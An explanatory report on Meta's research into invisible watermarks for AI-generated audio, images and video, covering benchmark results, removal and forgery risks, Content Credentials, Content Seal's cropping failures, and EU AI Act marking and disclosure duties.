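Training replaces short stretches of the marked speech with the unmarked original, silence or another recording. The localisation loss penalises the detector for every sample it labels wrongly, so the detector learns where the mark begins and ends. Training also filters the audio, adds noise, changes its speed or compresses it, to make the mark robust to such edits.

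Another loss keeps the mark inaudible. People can't hear a quiet sound if a louder one occupies the same frequency range at the same moment. The loss splits the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows, compares their loudness in each, and gives most weight to the segments where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech. In a listening test, the marked clips scored 77, clips marked by WavMark scored 72, and the originals scored 80. The margins of error were six or seven points, so the difference between the two watermarks may be due to chance.

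| Test | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy, average over 15 conditions | 96% | 85% |
| Detection accuracy after removal of low frequencies | 61% | 100% |
| Overlap of detected and true marked stretch, 1 second in 10 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

AudioSeal's detector was also about 100 times faster on average, and 485 times faster on unmarked audio. The accuracy figures overstate how accurate both systems would be in practice, because San Roman and colleagues chose the best detection threshold separately for each kind of edit, and a platform doesn't know how a clip has been edited. Even with these thresholds, AudioSeal's average false-positive rate was 4%. San Roman and colleagues point out that at a rate of 0.1%, a platform that handles a billion clips a day would have to check a million by hand.

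AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit payload to identify the model version. With 10,000 possible versions, it identified the right one for 56% of clips, averaged over the edits, and attributed about 12% of the clips it detected to the wrong one. WavMark identified the right version slightly less often but made only a third as many wrong attributions.

Later evidence from outside Meta is mostly favourable. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested openly available watermarks for the company Original Pictures Technologies. AudioSeal had the best combined score for quality, robustness, speed and cost among the openly licensed audio systems. Its bit accuracy after ordinary MP3 compression was 99.7%. WavMark reached 100%, but it lowered speech quality more and took nearly seven times as long to add the mark. When the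 audio was resampled to telephone quality, the bit accuracy of a streaming version of AudioSeal fell to chance, while that of the base version was 99.9%.

The detector raised no false alarms on 46 unmarked clips, but with so few clips, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 7.7%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,688 clips without a false alarm. Matching bits isn't conclusive either, because all 16 bits match by chance once in 65,536 tries on average.

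### Partial images, video and longer payloads

Like an edited recording, a picture may be only partly AI-generated. Someone may paste part of a generated image into a photograph, or an artist may use AI to fill in one corner. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, applied AudioSeal's approach to images. Their detector classifies each pixel as marked or unmarked and reads a 32-bit payload from the marked ones. The user chooses how much of a picture must be marked for the whole picture to count as watermarked.

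Watermark Anything read about 31 of the 32 bits when only a tenth of a small picture was marked. It could also separate five messages in five parts of one picture, even after mirroring and a change of contrast, but it failed when JPEG compression was added to these edits. Sander and colleagues found it difficult to train the system on longer messages, and the mark is sometimes visible as a repeating pattern, for instance in animal fur.

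Video watermarks must also withstand compression, which stores most frames as changes from their neighbours and weakens faint patterns. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) therefore included video compression among the edits used in training. To save time, the system computes a pattern for every fourth frame and copies it onto the next three, which can leave faint shadows when objects move. The extractor averages its readings over all frames. The first version carried 96 bits and a later one carries 256.

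Pixel Seal, from December 2025, also carries 256 bits and aims to make the mark harder to see. Earlier systems usually penalised differences between the marked and original pixels. This penalty is a poor measure of what people notice, because a change that is invisible in foliage can stand out in a clear sky. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *Pixel Seal* and trained the embedder against a second network, itself trained to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones. They began training with a strong, visible mark and gradually faded it. They also used larger images, because earlier systems were trained on small ones and left artefacts when they enlarged the pattern.

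On images cropped to half their area, then darkened and heavily compressed, Pixel Seal's bit accuracy was 91%, against 69% for the later version of Video Seal. The paper's experiments suggest that the size of the training images mattered more than the "adversarial-only training" named in its subtitle. Restoring a mild pixel penalty lowered bit accuracy on such edits from 94% to 91%, while training on small images lowered it to 68%. Without the gradual schedule, the networks learned no watermark.

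On video, bit accuracy after combined edits was only 68% to 70%. With a payload this long, though, that can be enough to detect the mark. The longer the payload, the smaller the share of bits that must match to rule out chance:

| Watermark | Payload | Matches needed for a false-positive rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark Anything | 32 bits | 30 (94%) |
| Stable Signature | 48 bits | 41 (85%) |
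| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 167 (65%) |

In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues on 85 photographs, Pixel Seal had the best combined score, 0.95, with its watermark strength set slightly below the default. At the default strength, it tied with Video Seal at 0.90. The score covers visual quality, survival of JPEG compression, speed and cost, but leaves out cropping, where the systems differed most. When cropping left a quarter of the image area, bit accuracy was 0.96 for Watermark Anything, 0.83 for Pixel Seal and 0.50, the level of chance, for Video Seal.

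Pixel Seal has more room for error than Watermark Anything when the tester already knows the payload, even though it gets a smaller share of its bits right. Its 0.83 is about 211 bits where the test needs 167, while Watermark Anything's 0.96 is about 31 bits where the test needs 30. After JPEG compression, Watermark Anything had the higher bit accuracy, but 2.4% of its pictures failed the matching test and none of Pixel Seal's did. A tester who doesn't know the payload needs every bit, however, and at the best-scoring strength Pixel Seal delivered all 256 for only 32% of the compressed pictures.

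The benchmark also shows that a detector can raise false alarms when it doesn't compare what it reads with the expected payload. The detector in TrustMark, another open system, reports a mark whenever its error correction finds a valid code. It reported one in 6% to 15% of unmarked photographs, depending on the version. When Kazempourradi and colleagues compared the same readings with the expected payload, the false alarms disappeared.

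### Marking the latent

Watermark Anything, Video Seal and Pixel Seal are post-hoc, so they don't solve the problem of open weights. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) returned to this problem in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*. Their embedder changes the latent before the decoder turns it into pixels. Because the latent is much smaller than the image, this took 3 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 63 for a comparable pixel watermark. Average bit accuracy was slightly lower, at 95.2% against 97.8%, and the difference was larger when several edits were combined, at 84% against 97%.

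The developer can then train the decoder to produce the marked pictures by itself. Stable Signature trains the decoder only on whether the extractor read the right bits, while the new method also gives it a marked picture to match. With the same watermark and decoder, the new method preserved 91% of the bits after combined edits, compared with at most 78% for Stable Signature's method.

The developer can instead put the mark into the network that produces the latents. The mark then doesn't depend on a decoder that users could replace, but it weakens when they fine-tune the network on their own images. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned a marked diffusion model on just 50 unmarked images, and bit accuracy fell to 82% with gentle training and 70% with more aggressive training. At least 51 of the mark's 64 bits (80%) must match to keep the false-positive rate below one in a million, so the average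 image is barely above the threshold after gentle fine-tuning and well below it after aggressive fine-tuning. People often fine-tune open models for a particular style or subject, so many could remove the mark unintentionally.

### Removal and forgery

The benchmark tests watermarks against ordinary handling such as compression and cropping, but someone trying to remove a mark can do much more. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof by outside researchers that a general class of attack removes invisible pixel-level watermarks, a description that fits Video Seal and Pixel Seal. They also cite a group that evaded detectors with changes less visible than those made by JPEG compression.

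In the Paris team's own attacks on Stable Signature, an outsider had to damage the picture noticeably to erase the mark, but someone with the extractor, or with the model's original encoder and decoder, could erase it with much less damage. Attempts to retrain the marked decoder until it stopped marking pictures produced visible flaws. When two customers merged their models to hide their identities, the bits that their signatures had in common survived. Fernandez and colleagues suggest codes designed to trace customers who collude in this way.

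The results for speech were similar. An attacker who had the detector's weights could make AudioSeal miss most marks while keeping the sound quality high. Attacks made without the weights had little effect unless they badly degraded the audio.

Someone can also forge a watermark by copying it onto another picture, which can make a genuine photograph look AI-generated or put the blame for a picture on another customer. Meta's list of tools includes WMForger, which forges watermarks without inside access to the system. The team developed it to test the security of watermarks. The false-alarm rate of 3.1 in 10 million covers only pictures that match by chance, so it excludes forgeries.

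The team's main defence is secrecy. San Roman and colleagues argue that a company can publish its training code, and even disclose that it marks its audio, as long as it keeps the detector's weights confidential. Rebuffi and colleagues accept that their watermark can still be removed, as any watermark can. Meta has published the weights of AudioSeal and Pixel Seal, so a company that uses them unchanged cannot rely on secrecy. To keep its detector secret, it would have to train its own networks, and people outside the company would then depend on it to check files.

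## What does this research contribute to the labelling of AI content?

A platform can label only the AI content it recognises, and in early 2026 Meta had few ways of recognising it. Its software could label a still image automatically if the tool that made it had added standard metadata to the file, which is information stored alongside the picture. For video and audio, Meta depended on people to disclose that they had used AI.

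The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) shows how badly labelling could fail. The Board is a panel of experts whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings as live footage from Haifa. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor its outside fact-checkers reviewed it. The poster hadn't disclosed the use of AI, so Meta's software had no basis for adding a label.

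In March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have given the video its "High Risk AI" label, which only the company's policy teams can apply. It also found that Meta's system relied too heavily on disclosure and occasional human review to handle the amount of AI content. People who pass off fake footage as news have a strong incentive not to disclose that it is fake.

The Board recommended that Meta add invisible watermarks and Content Credentials to everything its own AI tools produce, and that it invest in better detection. The Board was also concerned by reports that Meta labelled only part of its tools' output. It did not specify which watermark Meta should use. A watermark in Meta's tools would have helped with the Haifa video only if the video's maker had used one of those tools.

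### What a hidden mark adds

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. They attach a signed block of metadata, the manifest, to a file. The manifest can state which program made a picture, whether an AI model generated it and what edits followed. The signature identifies the signer and shows that nobody has changed the manifest since signing. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signature doesn't show that the statements in the manifest are true.

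A hash, a short code computed from the file's exact bytes, links the manifest to the picture. If someone recompresses the picture or saves it in another format, the hash no longer matches, even if the picture looks the same. A screenshot is a new file and has no manifest.

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive all of this. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* gives this as a reason for combining C2PA metadata with SynthID, Google's watermark. But a watermark carries far less information than metadata. The 256 bits of Pixel Seal would hold 32 letters of plain text, which is enough to identify a model or a database record, but not to describe how someone edited a picture.

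The C2PA standard also allows a "soft binding", in which a watermark links a picture to its manifest without relying on the file's exact bytes. A platform could then use the watermark to look up the manifest of a copy that had lost it. Robust watermarks like those the Paris team develops could be especially useful for this, although Nemecek and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to make a different picture match the same manifest.

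Content may be AI-generated even if no watermark is detected. The generator may not have added one, the detector may be unable to read it, or later edits may have destroyed it. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used labelling standards like C2PA. People who want to avoid a watermark can therefore choose from many generators.

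### From research code to Content Seal

FAIR and Inria released the code for Stable Signature in October 2023. In its announcement, *Stable Signature* (2023), Meta said only that it was exploring possible uses in its own models. In December 2024, Meta released Video Seal as open source and re-released Watermark Anything and AudioSeal under a permissive licence, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta unveils tool to watermark AI-generated videos* (2024).

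By November 2025 Meta was watermarking videos on its platforms. It listed three uses: detecting AI-generated videos, working out who posted a video first, and identifying the camera or software behind it. Its engineers cited Video Seal as an example of the best current methods but did not say it was the system they had deployed.

The engineers found that good laboratory results weren't enough. A watermark adds fine detail, which makes a video harder to compress. With the first version, a video needed about 20% more data for the same quality. The engineers reduced this increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark. They also noticed visible flaws in videos that scored well on automatic quality measures, so they had people inspect the results by eye.

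Processing speed was another problem. Graphics processors run the watermarking network faster than ordinary processors, but Meta's lacked hardware for encoding video and spent much of their time moving frames back and forth. Ordinary processors at first took more than twice as long. After tuning, they came within 5% of the graphics processors' speed for a single video and could handle several at once without slowing down. Meta gave no detection or false-positive rates, so its account is good evidence that watermarking video is practical for a large platform, but not that the detector is reliable.

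In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that adds an invisible watermark called Content Seal to every picture. Some earlier versions of Meta AI put a small visible logo in the corner, but the new model does not. People use Muse Image through Meta's app and website, so the company can add the watermark before anyone receives the picture and doesn't need an in-model watermark like Stable Signature.

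Content Seal is proprietary. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* reports that Meta said it had previously released open-source versions of the technology. This links the product to the open research but doesn't identify a particular method, so nobody outside Meta can assume that the published results for Pixel Seal or any other system apply to Content Seal.

Meta also previewed a web page where people can check a picture for the mark. In Engadget's trial, the page recognised new pictures, edited ones and screenshots of both, but not pictures from older Meta models. The reporter reached a daily limit after a handful of checks. The chatbot in the Meta AI app couldn't check pictures and wrongly answered that Meta AI does not automatically watermark them.

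Content Seal does not work with SynthID or Content Credentials. A newsroom that wants to know where a picture came from may therefore have to try several companies' detectors. A positive result for Content Seal means that someone generated or edited the picture with Meta AI, but it does not show how much of the picture is artificial.

Meta had already met this difficulty with its visible labels. It introduced the label "Made with AI" in May 2024, then found that the label also appeared on photographs and other content with minor AI edits. This surprised many creators, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes. A more reliable watermark would not have prevented the confusion, because AI tools had altered the content.

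### What cropping did to the mark

At the launch, Meta said that Content Seal stays in place "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Reuters tested the cropping claim within days. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, report that the detector recognised all 40 pictures they had generated with Muse Image, but missed 22 (55%) after they cropped the pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size.

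With only 40 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 40% to 69%, but even 40% is a high failure rate for an edit anyone can make on a phone in a few seconds. Other kinds of crop might give a different result. The Reuters report gives no results for unmarked photographs, so it can't be used to estimate the false positive rate.

Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping could destroy the signal. In laboratory tests, Stable Signature usually survived much more severe crops, but it was a different watermark tested under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't explain the failures. Meta may, for example, have chosen a fainter mark or a stricter detection threshold.

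According to Meta's guidance for users, a negative result means that Meta AI is unlikely to have processed the picture. This can be badly wrong for cropped pictures. If half of the cropped pictures people check come from Muse Image, and the detector misses 55% of those but never raises a false alarm, about 35% of its negative results would be wrong. If only one picture in ten came from Muse Image, a negative result would only lower the probability that a picture came from it from 10% to about 6%.

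Siwei Lyu, who studies image forensics at the State University of New York at Buffalo and had not evaluated Meta's tool, said that watermarks can work very well while intact, but that cropping, resizing, heavy compression or editing may weaken them. Sarah Barrington, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none.

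Barrington's figure is plausible for ordinary sharing. If people cropped one picture in five as heavily as Reuters did and left the others alone, the detector would find 89% of all the pictures. The figure is much less reassuring for deliberate deception, because someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can crop the picture, run it through the public detector and try again until the mark is gone. The daily limit slows this down a little.

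### When a credential contradicts a watermark

If a platform uses both watermarks and Content Credentials, it has a second source of information when one fails, but the two can disagree. Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this in March 2026 with 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. They marked each one with Pixel Seal, then signed it with a manifest that described it as the product of an ordinary photo editor and didn't mention AI. The signature was valid and the watermark was readable, so each check succeeded by itself, but only the watermark indicated that the picture was AI-generated.

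Nemecek and colleagues didn't have to break any cryptography to do this. In an honest manifest, the signer can use the source type field to state that a trained model made the picture. They left this field out, which the standard allows, and named a photo editor as the software.

They propose that platforms check both signals together:

| | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
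| Valid credential | Consistent if the credential discloses AI, contradictory if it does not | Only the credential to go on |
| No valid credential | Only the watermark to go on | No information |

This joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that Nemecek and colleagues had compressed, cropped slightly or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. These edits were mild, and the detector knew which payload to expect, so the perfect score mostly reflects how well Pixel Seal survives ordinary handling. The researchers also used a certificate they had signed themselves. A platform that trusts only recognised signers would presumably reject it, so someone trying to deceive that platform would need to sign the picture with a tool it trusts.

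A contradiction between the credential and the watermark justifies a closer look at the file, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. The credential may conceal the use of AI, or someone may have forged the watermark on a genuine photograph. The check also fails if someone removes the watermark before signing the file. Nemecek and colleagues point out that one signal is then missing, but the same is true of any genuine photograph that has a credential and no AI watermark.

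Other companies now combine the two methods in their products. The French company Mistral began adding watermarks and C2PA metadata to AI output on 2 December 2026, according to its announcement, *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. Both are on by default in its assistant, Vibe, but developers who build on its models have to opt in.

### The duty to mark and the duty to disclose

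Mistral gave compliance with the EU AI Act as one of its reasons. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending law gave providers until 2 December for systems that were already on the market before then, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers do not have to mark content that they made available before August.

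Under a separate duty in Article 50(4), people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must tell their audience that they used AI. A watermark helps with the first duty, but people can't see it, so it can't satisfy the second unless somebody turns it into a visible label.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies meet both duties. The first section covers marking and detection by providers, and the second covers labelling by the people and organisations that use the systems. Companies can sign either section, but not individual commitments within it. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while others must prove it another way, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations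 had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta under the first section but not the second.

Meta had stayed out of an earlier EU code for general-purpose AI models (PPC Land, 2026). Markus Reinisch, its head of public policy for Europe, presented the new signature as part of the company's existing labelling work. But in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) also warned that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. The concern about overwhelming people applies more to visible labels than to watermarks, which can stay in a file unnoticed. Reinisch also promised to help keep the approach interoperable, but Content Seal was not interoperable with the main alternatives at its launch.

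Meta tightened its disclosure rules for Facebook and Instagram on 2 December. Users already had to disclose realistic AI-generated video and audio, and must now also disclose photorealistic still images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). When Meta detects such content without a label, it stops recommending the post, and the creator can then add the label or ask for a review. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly break the rule will also lose recommendations. Obviously unreal content and images with minimal edits are exempt. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much AI content it already leaves up.

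InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) reports that Instagram now warns people while they are posting if it finds a watermark or another sign of AI tools. This should catch many people who forgot to disclose their use of AI or didn't know they had to. It will do less about a page like the one that posted the Haifa video, because its owners could choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark. Meta acknowledges that its detection misses some AI content and wrongly flags other content, and a false alarm can now reduce a creator's audience.

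Meta is also introducing a label for photographs that people take with a camera, first for those from its own apps and later for those from other apps. The label gives viewers positive evidence that a photograph is genuine, which they can't get from the absence of an AI watermark.
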